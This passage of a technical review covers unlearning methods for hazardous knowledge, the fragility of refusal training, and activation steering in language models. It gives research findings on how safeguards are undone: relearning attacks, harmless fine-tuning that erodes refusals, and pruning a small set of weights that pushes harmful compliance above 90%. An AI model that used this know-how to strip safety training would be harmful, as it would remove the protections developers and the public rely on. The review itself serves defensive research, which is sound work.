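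Their own method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), applies this idea to the loss. It removes the average and the strongest directions from the activations before computing the RMU or MLP breaking loss, so training is steered toward changes along the weaker directions. CIR filters the update instead, so the two methods can be combined.

### What each filter contributes

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on 203 cybersecurity questions from WMDP, in percent. For the relearning test, Xiao and colleagues retrained on four-fifths of the material.

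| Method | MMLU | WMDP accuracy after unlearning | WMDP accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

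Adding both filters, CIR and MCU, to RMU improved precision and durability. The model kept nearly all of its general ability, and its accuracy after relearning was 11 points lower than with plain RMU. CIR accounted for almost all of the gain in precision. MCU improved durability mainly when CIR was already in place. On its own, it barely helped RMU and lowered the MMLU score further. The choice of loss also mattered, since even the best version of RMU ended with higher accuracy after relearning than MLP breaking with CIR.

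*Sharpness-aware minimization*, which trains the model so that small changes to its weights do not undo the unlearning, is a strong competitor to MCU. Combined with MLP breaking and CIR, it limited accuracy after relearning to 28.5%, better than MCU's 31.6%. On biology questions MCU did better, with 26.4% against 31.4%. Xiao and colleagues describe the benefits of sharpness-aware minimization as limited and inconsistent, but its results with CIR are closer to MCU's than that description suggests.

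The best evidence that the choice of directions matters comes from a test that kept their number fixed. On top of MLP breaking and CIR, the team removed the 32 strongest directions, the next 32, or 32 random ones. Accuracy after relearning was 31.6%, 36.9% and 37.6% respectively, while MMLU scores stayed within half a point. The removal also held up when a tester with access to the original model trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original's activations. Accuracy on the remaining questions reached only 28.7%.

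### RepSelect

RepSelect, which Sondej and colleagues published in June 2026, simplifies CIR and extends it to behavior. It adds up the gradients for the whole forget set, filters the total and applies it in a single step. The filter weakens the strongest directions rather than deleting them. It keeps a fraction λ_min/λᵢ of the update along each of the 512 strongest directions, where λᵢ is that direction's strength and λ_min is the strength of the weakest of the 512. For a direction 20 times as strong as the weakest, that is 5%. Directions outside the 512 are unaffected.

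CIR assumes that common content is irrelevant, which works less well for a tendency such as flattery that may appear in many texts. Unlearning also has little to target when the model isn't flattering anyone. RepSelect therefore trains a temporary LoRA adapter to bring out the behavior, calculates the update with the adapter in place, and then discards the adapter. Skipping this step made no difference on WMDP but reduced the benefit by 14% to 66% on the other datasets.

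Sondej and colleagues tested three models on five datasets, which covered biology, cybersecurity, facts about real people, cruelty to animals and flattery. They stopped each method once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had changed by the same small amount. After relearning, they measured the average probability of the tokens in the unwanted answers. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect lowered this probability 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five older methods did, with a median of 10 times.

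These ratios are so large partly because the older methods achieved very little within the limit on damage, as the percentages for Llama 3.1 8B on biology show.

| Method | Probability before relearning | Probability after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 16.8 |
| NPO | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| RepSelect | 2.0 | 3.8 |

NPO, the best of the older methods here, removed only 2.3 points to begin with, so most of its deficit reflects how much it can remove without causing damage rather than how durable the removal is. But RepSelect's removal was also more durable. Relearning restored about an eighth of it, compared with nearly half of NPO's. Benign fine-tuning had almost no effect on RepSelect's removal, and the probability was 2.1% after training on harmless biology text.

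Animal cruelty is a cleaner test of durability because the older methods initially suppressed it in Llama as effectively as RepSelect did. Relearning completely reversed the older methods' effect. Some of RepSelect's effect remained, but it was small, a reduction in probability of about 13% per token. Sondej and colleagues point out that this compounds, so a particular 50-token answer becomes about a thousand times less likely. However, that figure applies only to one exact answer, and a model can express the same cruelty in other words.

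Making RepSelect stronger does eventually reduce precision. On the biology task, Sondej and colleagues varied the limit on damage a hundredfold. The probability after relearning fell from 7.7% at the strictest limit to 0.5% at the loosest, where MMLU had dropped from 71% to 49%. No older method got below 11% at any limit. So developers using RepSelect eventually have to trade precision for durability, but choosing better directions can improve both.

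These results seem to conflict with those for AlphaEdit, which also writes to directions that ordinary text rarely uses, but whose edits to Llama 2 faded faster than MEMIT's. This may be because AlphaEdit was inserting facts rather than removing them. An inserted fact works only while the rest of the model produces the right key and processes the result correctly, so drift can easily break it. Drift is much less likely to rebuild a fact that unlearning has scrambled.

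### Changing the layers that look up a fact

The methods above choose directions within a layer, but the choice of layers also affects durability. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) divides factual recall into two stages. When a model reads an athlete's name, certain MLP layers look up facts about the athlete and add them to the activations. Other parts of the model then extract the relevant fact and turn it into an answer.

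Researchers often locate facts by finding which components affect the model's output, as in ROME's restoration test. Guo and colleagues call this *output tracing* and found that it tends to select components from the extraction stage. An edit there can change the answer to one question but leave the fact in the activations, where a differently worded question can still retrieve it.

To find the lookup stage for athletes, they trained simple classifiers to predict each athlete's sport from the activations at every layer, and chose the MLPs in the layers where accuracy rose fastest. COUNTERFACT's answers are too varied for this method, so for that dataset they identified the components that produce the answer and traced which MLPs feed information to them. They then fine-tuned only the selected components in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Some edits changed the sport that the model associates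 with 16 or 64 athletes, and others changed it to golf for every basketball player.

Guo and colleagues report that edits to the lookup stage remained more effective when they switched the test format to multiple-choice questions. They also retrained the edited models on the correct answers for half of the edited facts, and those for the other half returned slowly or not at all. The lookup edits also had fewer side effects. Edits guided by output tracing often did no better than training the whole model, and sometimes did worse.

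The team trained the same number of weights for each way of choosing components, so the difference in results came from the role of those weights in recalling the fact, not from how many were trained. The right weights are hard to find in practice, since the two datasets needed different analyses, both partly manual. The experiments also mostly replaced facts with false ones, which is not quite the same as removing them.

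### Weights that later training cannot move

*Distance Is Not Enough*, which Yi Chen, Hanna Hsieh and colleagues published in August 2026, applies a similar idea to individual weights. In a linear layer, the gradient for the weight that connects input j to output i is

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢxⱼ

where xⱼ is the activation of that input and δᵢ is the error signal at the output. If xⱼ is zero on all the later training data, the gradient is zero too, and the weight stays where it is. (Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly during training, is an exception.) An unlearning edit should therefore survive later training on ordinary data if it changes weights whose inputs are active on the forget set but idle on the retain set.

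Hardly any inputs are completely idle in practice, so Chen and colleagues compare how active they are. Let fⱼ and rⱼ be the typical size of input j on the forget set and the retain set. They score each weight's importance to the two sets as

Fᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| fⱼ/rⱼ  and  Rᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| rⱼ/fⱼ

If D contains the squared change that unlearning made to each weight, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap is

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

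where cos is cosine similarity. The score is high when unlearning mainly changed weights that matter to the forget set and not to the retain set.

Suppose a layer has three weights of size 1. The first weight's input is four times as active on the forget set as on the retain set, the second's is equally active on both, and the third's is four times as active on the retain set as on the forget set. Then F = (4, 1, 0.25) and R = (0.25, 1, 4). Deleting the first weight gives a FRAG of 0.91 and deleting the third gives −0.91, though both move the model a distance of 1. Changing all three weights by 1 moves the model a distance of 1.73 but gives a FRAG of zero, because the change favors neither set.

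### Evidence against the distance hypothesis

Siddiqui and colleagues proposed that unlearning lasts when it moves a model far from its original weights. Chen and colleagues tested whether this distance or FRAG better predicts how much forgotten content returns. They retrained 30 unlearned versions of two Llama 3.2 models, with one and three billion weights, on both the forget set and the retain set. A higher score on either measure should go with less recovery, so a good predictor should have a correlation with recovery close to −1.

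| Models compared | Correlation with distance | Correlation with FRAG |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| One billion weights | −0.56 | −0.92 |
| Three billion weights | −0.17 | −0.72 |
| All except those unlearned with the team's own method | −0.10 | −0.74 |

The last row matters because the team designed an unlearning method around the same idea as FRAG, which could have inflated FRAG's score. Excluding that method hardly changes FRAG's correlation, but it leaves distance predicting almost nothing.

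How far a method moves a model can be a misleading guide to how durable the forgetting is. An older pruning method, which deletes neurons, moved the larger model over a hundred times as far as NPO did, yet more of the forgotten content came back. The team also added random noise to the MLP weights of Qwen2.5-14B, moving it about as far as their own unlearning method did. Accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2% and did not rise after retraining. That lack of recovery could make the noisy model look durable, but only because it had forgotten so little.

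Siddiqui and colleagues' claim concerned models that had really forgotten something, so the noise result is not a fair test of it. The correlations are stronger evidence, but they come from facts about fictional authors that the models had learned through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found such facts easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. FRAG also distinguishes poorly among methods that change every weight slightly, though it separates them from pruning. These results show that distance is not a reliable predictor in language models, but moving the weights far and then repairing the model, as Siddiqui and colleagues did with image classifiers, could still work.

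### The cost of pruning

The team's own method, Forget-Retain Pruning, ranks the weights in each MLP row by their importance to the forget set, with a penalty for weights that are also important to the retain set, and sets the top 3% to zero. In Qwen2.5-14B, it lowered cybersecurity accuracy from 58.3% to 42.9%. Retraining on the retain set did not restore the knowledge, and accuracy was 41.7% afterward. With RMU, accuracy fell to 47.9% but rose to 55.2% after retraining.

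However, pruning lowered the model's MMLU score from 0.788 to 0.668, while RMU left it at 0.782. In this comparison, the more durable method was much less precise, as the conjecture predicts, even though it removes weights chosen for selectivity. Pruning also left accuracy well above the 25% expected from guessing.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nearly every weight matters somewhat to both sets, which is a likely reason for the damage. This is the problem of superposition again. CIR and RepSelect can avoid it by selecting a combination of many activation elements that ordinary text rarely uses, even if it uses each element often. Pruning cannot separate the two sets this way. That may be why these direction-based methods reduce general ability so much less, though nobody seems to have tested them and Forget-Retain Pruning under the same conditions.

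When the loss of general ability is equal, pruning does still have an advantage over RMU. Chen and colleagues varied the strength of both on the smaller Llama model and compared versions that performed about equally well on the retain set. Much less of the forgotten content came back after pruning, with increases in extraction strength between about a half and a fifth of those after RMU. (Extraction strength runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily a model completes a forgotten answer.)

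### How far the protection extends

The idle-input argument applies to retraining on ordinary data. If the retraining data includes the forgotten material, those inputs become active again and the weights can move. In the three-billion-weight Llama model, extraction strength after retraining on the retain set alone was 0.12 for RMU and 0.13 for pruning. Adding the forget set to the retraining data raised it to 0.76 for RMU but only 0.20 for pruning, so much of pruning's durability remained and RMU's did not.

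With enough training, the knowledge came back after every removal method that Chen and colleagues tested. After ten passes through both sets, extraction strength in the one-billion-weight model was 0.999 for RMU, 0.82 for NPO and 0.75 for pruning. A model that had never learned the facts reached only 0.37 with the same training. Learning the facts afresh therefore can't explain all of the pruned model's recovery, which suggests that the model had kept some trace of them.

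Tests of the direction-based methods have used little retraining. For biology, Sondej and colleagues retrained with ten passes over 282 short sentences, which covered different facts from the ones they tested. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data withstood retraining on about 300 million tokens. RepSelect takes far less compute than training a model from scratch on filtered data, but these experiments do not show that it protects as well.

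Most of the models had 14 billion weights or fewer. The largest, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, has 15.7 billion but uses only 2.4 billion for each token. The forget sets were also small, with a few hundred questions on biology or cybersecurity. Sondej and Yang estimate that making a model safe in these fields would require removing orders of magnitude more facts. With a forget set that large, more of the dangerous content might lie in directions that many of its texts share, which these filters protect.

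## Training a model to refuse harmful requests

The usual alternative to removing hazardous knowledge is to train the model to refuse requests for it. Later training on a hundred harmless examples can undo most of the effect. The conjecture would predict a more durable result, because refusal training looks like a diffuse intervention that can change every weight and use thousands of varied requests. But refusals seem to depend on a much smaller change than the training allows.

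### How refusal training works

Refusal training usually begins with imitation. A developer mixes ordinary requests and good answers with harmful requests and refusals, then minimizes

L = −E[Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

where x is the request and yₜ is token t of the example answer. The loss has no separate term for safety, so a refusal is just one more answer to copy. A few can be enough. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the examples and the model then responded safely to roughly 95% of toxic prompts.

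Preference training often follows. For each request, the developer supplies a preferred answer y⁺, such as a refusal, and a rejected answer y⁻. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, minimizes

L = −E log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))])

where π₀ is the model before this stage and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This raises the probability of the refusal relative to that of the harmful answer. (NPO, the unlearning method, is the same loss without the preferred answer.) Reinforcement learning from human feedback instead trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and rewards the chat model for answers that score well.

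None of these losses requires a deep change, because a model that has only been pretrained can already continue a refusal once it has been started. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no refusal training. It produced harmful answers 69% of the time. When they began its answer with a phrase such as "I cannot", the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase.

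Refusal training can therefore succeed by changing little more than the opening words of an answer, and that seems to be mostly what it does. The chat version of the same model began 96% of its answers to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When predicting the text of harmful answers, the chat model differed sharply from the base model on the first few tokens and much less after that.

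Training can make harmful answers rare by changing only how often the model starts to comply. Suppose a base model starts to comply with a harmful request 70% of the time and, once started, continues 90% of the time. It then gives a harmful answer 63% of the time. If training lowers the rate of starting to 1%, the model gives a harmful answer only 0.9% of the time, even though it is still 90% likely to continue once started. Qi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the chat model, which continued 42% of harmful answers when given the first five tokens and 57% when given the first 40.

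Ordinary training does not correct this. Human-written example answers almost never begin to comply and then refuse, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces the harmful openings that reinforcement learning could penalize. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds the argument that once the opening settles how an answer will go, changing the weights has little effect on the later tokens, so nearly all of the gradient falls on the first few.

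### How harmless training weakens refusals

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and a different group of colleagues reported that fine-tuning a chat model can weaken its refusals even when the data is harmless. The size of the effect varies widely with the data and the model. In the 2024 experiments, training Llama 2 7B to summarize dialogues raised its harmful-compliance rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, while training it on math problems raised the rate only to 3.3%. Gemma 1.1 7B's rate barely changed in either case.

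The broadest recent test covers 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained most of them with LoRA on 1,600 harmless examples. Training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, raised the rate at which the seven main models complied with harmful requests by a median of 22 points, and coding instructions raised it by 15. Math problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect on refusals, although math raised the rate by 23 to 35 points in OLMo 2 13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports substantial damage to refusals from LoRA training on the same math problems in Llama 3.1 8B, where Cao and colleagues found none. Repeating a run with a different random seed could change the rate by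 up to 26 points, so a developer can't assume that a type of data is safe because it was safe once.

Most of these figures come from automatic judges, which can exaggerate the damage. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) trained a small multilingual model, Tiny Aya Global, on harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. The share of Korean answers to harmful prompts that their judge flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%. Three native Korean readers, who did not know which model had written each answer, each found a rise only about 40% to 75% as large. The share of Korean answers to harmless prompts that the judge flagged also rose, by 5.5 percentage points, so the judge was probably reacting in part to a new style of writing. The English answers showed no detectable change, and the Korean rise persisted when the training data contained no Korean.

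### Looking for refusal in the weights

If refusal depends on a small part of a model, protecting that part might preserve refusal. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, estimated how much each weight in two Llama 2 chat models mattered for refusals and for ordinary answers. About 3% of the weights mattered mainly for refusals. Removing them from the 7B model raised the rate at which it complied with harmful requests from zero to over 90%, while its average accuracy on six general tasks, previously 58%, stayed above 50%. A similar analysis of directions found that about 2.5% of the ranks in each matrix, fewer than 100 out of 4,096, also mattered mainly for refusals.

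When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that scored highest for refusals, including those that ordinary answers also needed, the model's accuracy fell to about 35%. Much of what a model needs to refuse a request, such as the ability to understand it, is not specific to refusing.

Freezing the refusal weights gave little protection. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the harmful-compliance rate was 94% with nothing frozen, 94% with 48% of the weights frozen and 89% with 67% frozen. Freezing two-thirds of the weights helped more with only ten examples, cutting the rate from 53% to 23%. So fine-tuning can disable refusals without changing the weights they depend on. Wei and colleagues suggest that it does this by creating new pathways around the original mechanism.

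*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with layers. The researchers fine-tuned models on harmful examples, a harsher test, and then replaced the damaged model's activations at one layer with the original model's. In Llama 3.1 8B, doing this at about layer 15 of 32 was enough to restore refusals. But when they froze the layers up to and slightly beyond that point and repeated the training, refusals disappeared anyway, and restoring them now required replacing activations at layer 27 or 28. Freezing helped mainly when harmful examples entered the training data by accident. When about 5% of a small dataset was harmful, refusal rates stayed between 74% and 92%, but at 15% most of the protection was gone.

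Another hope is that safety occupies its own *subspace*, a set of directions that later training could avoid. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models. They took the weight difference between each aligned model and its base version, found its strongest directions, and kept only the part of later updates that lay along them. These updates improved math skill more than updates confined to random directions, but they also increased harmfulness more when the training data was harmful. When the researchers removed those directions from an update trained on a mixture of math and harmful examples, the gain in math skill and the increase in harmfulness shrank together, so the directions were not specific to safety.

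Ponkshe and colleagues also found no separate region for harmful prompts in the activations, which seems to conflict with the many experiments where a simple probe distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. Both findings can be true because two groups of prompts may share nearly all of their strong directions and still differ along one. That one difference is enough for a monitor, but a defense that filters weight updates works only if later learning stays out of the protected directions, which is hard to ensure.

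### Fisher sensitivity and the routing account

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo and colleagues try to explain the fragility by measuring how strongly refusals react to small changes in the weights. Their measure is *Fisher information*. If g is the gradient of log π(y|x) with respect to the weights, then

F = E[ggᵀ]

and a small weight change Δ alters the model's behavior on those inputs by about ½ΔᵀFΔ. The largest eigenvalue of F, which they call sharpness, gives the sensitivity in the worst direction. For example, with a sharpness of 2, a step of length 0.1 in that direction changes behavior by 0.01. If sharpness rises 11.2-fold, the same step changes it by 0.112, and a step of only 0.03 does as much as the original one did.

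For refusals, the strongest direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity, compared with 27% for a set of science questions. In the next-to-last layer, the figures were 72% and 22%. Sensitivity to refusals was concentrated in few directions even though training could change every weight. Extra refusal training also made the model less sensitive overall, reducing sharpness about 100-fold in most layers.

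Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. Sharpness for refusals kept falling in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's final MLP matrix, compared with 1.2-fold for the science questions. The fine-tuning also raised the harmful-compliance rate from 0% to 85.7% in a Llama 3.1 8B model that had received 256 extra safety examples, and from 0% to 59.6% in one that had received 10,000. A version trained with DPO reached 67%, so the fragility does not come only from imitation training.

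They describe this as a *routing* failure, in which the model still represents harmful content but no longer connects it to a refusal. To test this, they decoded each layer's activations into words at the point where the answer begins. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal words still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliant words grew earlier and ended higher. They also copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, a technique called *activation patching*. Patching the last layer restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal words over compliant ones.

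Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The last layer's output almost completely determines the next word, so replacing it with the safe model's output would transfer that model's choice regardless of where the damage occurred. The loss of refusals may also have caused part of the rise in sharpness, rather than resulting from it. The sharpness estimate uses gradients toward fixed refusal texts, and such gradients tend to grow when a model assigns those texts lower probability.

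The damage extended beyond refusals, as the 85.7% model's MMLU score fell from 66% to 52%. Qwen2.5 7B is a cleaner case because its harmful-compliance rate rose from 0% to 72% while its MMLU score fell only from 74% to 71%.

A rival explanation is that the damage comes from examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. For the Llama model with 256 safety examples, the harmful-compliance rate was then 54%, compared with 83% for random examples. Conflict made the damage worse, but minimizing conflict did not prevent the collapse.

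Cao and colleagues' experiment is better evidence for the general form of the routing account. They trained linear probes on each original model to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, then applied the same probes to its fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the fine-tuned models kept at least 97% of the original separation between the two groups, even in a model that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, models whose refusals had weakened kept a median of 38% of the separation, compared with 87% in the others. The harmful requests that a model answered had moved furthest toward the harmless side.

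*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that take speech as input, where fine-tuning suppresses refusal but leaves the detection of harmful requests intact.

However, the evidence suggests that the break occurs before the final layer. In Cao and colleagues' models, the two groups began to differ between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers. Lee and colleagues' result also supports an earlier break, since patching halfway up Llama restored refusals even though the layers above kept their changes. Guo and colleagues may have seen a later effect because they patched only one token position, so attention could still bring in damaged activations from the rest of the prompt.

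The information that survives is also less than a full understanding of safety. Lee and colleagues found that base models without any refusal training separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as their chat versions did, so fine-tuning seems to have preserved a distinction that pretraining created. On requests from sources not used to train the probes, Cao and colleagues' probes were less accurate even before refusals were weakened, and afterward they kept a median of 84% of their separation at the request. A probe can also show only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

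### Restoring refusals

Refusals are easy to restore, as expected if the distinction remains and only its link to the answer has broken. Guo and colleagues brought the harmful-compliance rate back to 0% with 10 safety examples after the fine-tuning on 100 examples, and with 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. Scores on general knowledge changed little in most cases, though one Llama model lost 11 points on a test of yes-or-no questions.

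Starting each answer with a refusal phrase also helped, without any change to the weights. It lowered the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the worst-affected Llama model. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the safety representations are intact. But Qi and colleagues got a similar effect in base models, so the drop may show only that a language model tends to finish the sentence it has started.

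Recovery with ten examples is better evidence, but it lacks a control used in some relearning tests, a model that never had the behavior or knowledge being recovered. In this case, the control would be a base model trained only on Alpaca and then given the same ten examples. The tests after recovery also focused on harmful requests and general knowledge, so they could fail to detect whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

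Still, refusals are easy to remove and restore, which fits how quickly suppressed knowledge returns after unlearning. Refusal training leaves the harmful knowledge in place, and benign fine-tuning leaves the model able to recognize a harmful request. Each step mainly changes how the model uses the knowledge and abilities it already has, so little training is needed for either.

### Protecting refusals from later training

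A developer who releases an open model can act only before others fine-tune it. One option is to train the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 256 answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal, along with ordinary instructions to preserve its other behavior. The model then continued only 3% to 5% of partly written harmful answers, compared with 42% to 57% before, and its general quality barely fell. Its refusals also held up better under benign fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning could still remove them.

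*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) makes refusals deeper by organizing preference training into stages. This suppressed the text between tokens 20 and 100 of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did. Depth within an answer differs from durability under later training, though, and the evidence that depth improves durability comes mainly from Qi and colleagues' work on a 2023 model.

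The remaining defenses need the cooperation of whoever does the later training, such as a company that sells fine-tuning as a service. The simplest defense limits how the weights can change. Guo and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA and with sharpness-aware training. The table shows results, in percent, for models that had received 256 extra safety examples. Before the later training, Llama and Qwen both had a harmful-compliance rate of zero, and their MMLU scores were 66 and 74, respectively.

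| Model | Later training | Harmful compliance after 100 examples | Harmful compliance after 5,000 | MMLU after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Full | 85.7 | 74.8 | 30.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA | 24.5 | 58.8 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Full, sharpness-aware | 77.6 | 67.3 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Full | 72.4 | 69.4 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LoRA | 0.1 | 21.2 | 71.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Full, sharpness-aware | 18.7 | 52.1 | 61.5 |

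LoRA helped most, but it protected less as the amount of data grew. Sharpness-aware training did little for Llama. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples brought Llama's MMLU score close to the 25% expected from guessing, so these settings damaged the model in general and may overstate the effects a careful developer would see.

A more targeted method protects the tokens where refusals are weakest. Qi and colleagues multiply the gradient at each token t by

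wₜ = 2/(1 + rₜ^βₜ)

where rₜ is the probability the model now gives that token, divided by the probability the original chat model gave it. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely. They set β to 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 after that, with a milder 0.5 for the first. If training has made a token ten times as likely, the weight is 0.02 with β = 2 but 0.89 with β = 0.1, so learning nearly stops near the start of the answer and continues almost normally later.

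With this constraint, training Llama 2 on dialogue summaries raised its harmful-compliance rate to 3.2%, compared with 23.4% without it, and the summaries were nearly as good. On math, the constraint lowered accuracy by about four points. After training on harmful examples, the compliance rate was 4.6% with the constraint and 88.9% without it. These results are good evidence that the opening words matter. They also show a narrow constraint making a broad training process safer, though it only helps if the person doing the training uses it.

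Selecting training data carefully can help preserve refusals without a special loss function. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models on 3,000 of 15,000 harmless examples, chosen by the size of their gradients. For Qwen2.5 7B, the harmful-compliance rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the largest gradients, 12.7% with a random choice and 5.8% with mid-sized gradients. The examples with large gradients often demanded very short answers, unlike the aligned model's usual style, and training on them moved the model back toward its pretrained behavior, as one theory of inevitable drift predicts. Examples with the smallest gradients preserved refusals even better, but models trained on them learned the new tasks slightly less well.

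Finally, a developer can mix refusals into the later training data. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that 150 random safety examples lowered an average harmfulness score from 2.37 to 1.48, and that 150 chosen for varied topics and clear refusals lowered it to 1.19. But in *DataRx* (2026), increasing the share of examples from one safety dataset made models less safe. A few examples from a higher-quality dataset helped a lot, but adding more sometimes reversed part of the gain.

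Nikkumbh and colleagues compared mixing with *gradient surgery*, which alters each training update to reduce its conflict with refusals. With 47 of the model's own refusals, gradient surgery cut the rise in flagged Korean answers from 12.7 points to 4.4. Mixing five copies of the same refusals into the training data reduced the rise further, but the model also refused harmless requests more often, so the more durable refusals applied more broadly than intended.

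## Steering a model's activations

Steering changes a model's activations and leaves its weights alone, unlike fine-tuning, editing and unlearning. The change can be as small as one direction at one layer, but its scope is wide because it applies to whatever the model is writing.

### How contrastive activation addition works

Much steering research builds on *contrastive activation addition* (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). It starts with pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same two-option question, for instance whether the model agrees to a change that would make it speak in more slang. One prompt ends with the letter of the answer that shows the target behavior, here accepting the change, and the other ends with the opposite letter. Since only the letter differs, subtracting one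 set of activations from the other cancels most of what concerns slang or the wording of the question. The steering vector is the average difference,

v = (1/N) Σᵢ [a(qᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(qᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

where N is the number of pairs, qᵢ is a question, yᵢ⁺ and yᵢ⁻ are the two letters, and a is the activation vector of a chosen layer at the letter.

To choose the layer, Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer in turn and looked for the largest effect on held-out questions. In Llama 2 7B this was layer 13 of 32. Then, at every token after the user's prompt, the program replaces that layer's activations h with

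h + αv

A positive strength α encourages the behavior and a negative one discourages it. In Llama 2 13B, adding the vector for accepting changes raised the average probability of answers that accept changes from 57% to 83%, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 45%. The vector for flattery failed when added, lowering the probability of flattering answers from 63% to 60%.

*Persona vectors*, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, automate this process for character traits. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a written description of the trait. A language model writes instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, and the target model answers questions under both. A judge model discards answers that don't follow the instruction. The vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers,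 taken over whole answers rather than a single letter.

### Durability without a stored change

Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who runs the model without adding the vector gets the original behavior. RMU, the unlearning method, instead trains the weights to produce a steered state by themselves. Even with the vector added, steering may work on some prompts and not others, weaken during a conversation, or stop working after someone fine-tunes the model.

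### Reliability across prompts

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested CAA on 36 behaviors in the chat version of Llama 2 7B. On average, steering made the desired answer more likely, but it made that answer less likely on about a third of the test questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behavior. These figures count even tiny decreases, so they overstate how often a user would notice a failure.

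The best steering vectors came from pairs whose activation differences pointed in similar directions. Suppose two pairs give the differences (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5). Their average, (2, 0), has a cosine similarity of 97% to each. If the differences are instead (1, 2) and (1, −2), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 45%, so the averaged vector represents neither pair well. A developer can measure this agreement before steering the model.

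These tests used multiple-choice questions on a 2023 model. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) studied longer writing in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They used the persona-vector recipe to make vectors for 36 writing preferences in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Vectors for a formal tone and for rhetorical questions worked well in both models. Those for rhyme and screenplay format worked poorly, perhaps because these styles matter only at certain places in a text, while the vector is applied equally to every token. Many vectors tuned on short general questions also lost much of their effect when the model had to summarize a document or write an email, although the one for tweet style became stronger. The two settings used different judge models and scales, which may explain part of the difference. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language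 Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that even minor rephrasing often weakens a vector.

### Strength and fluency

A larger α can strengthen a weak effect, but it also pushes activations further from those the model normally produces. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. A judge model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero.

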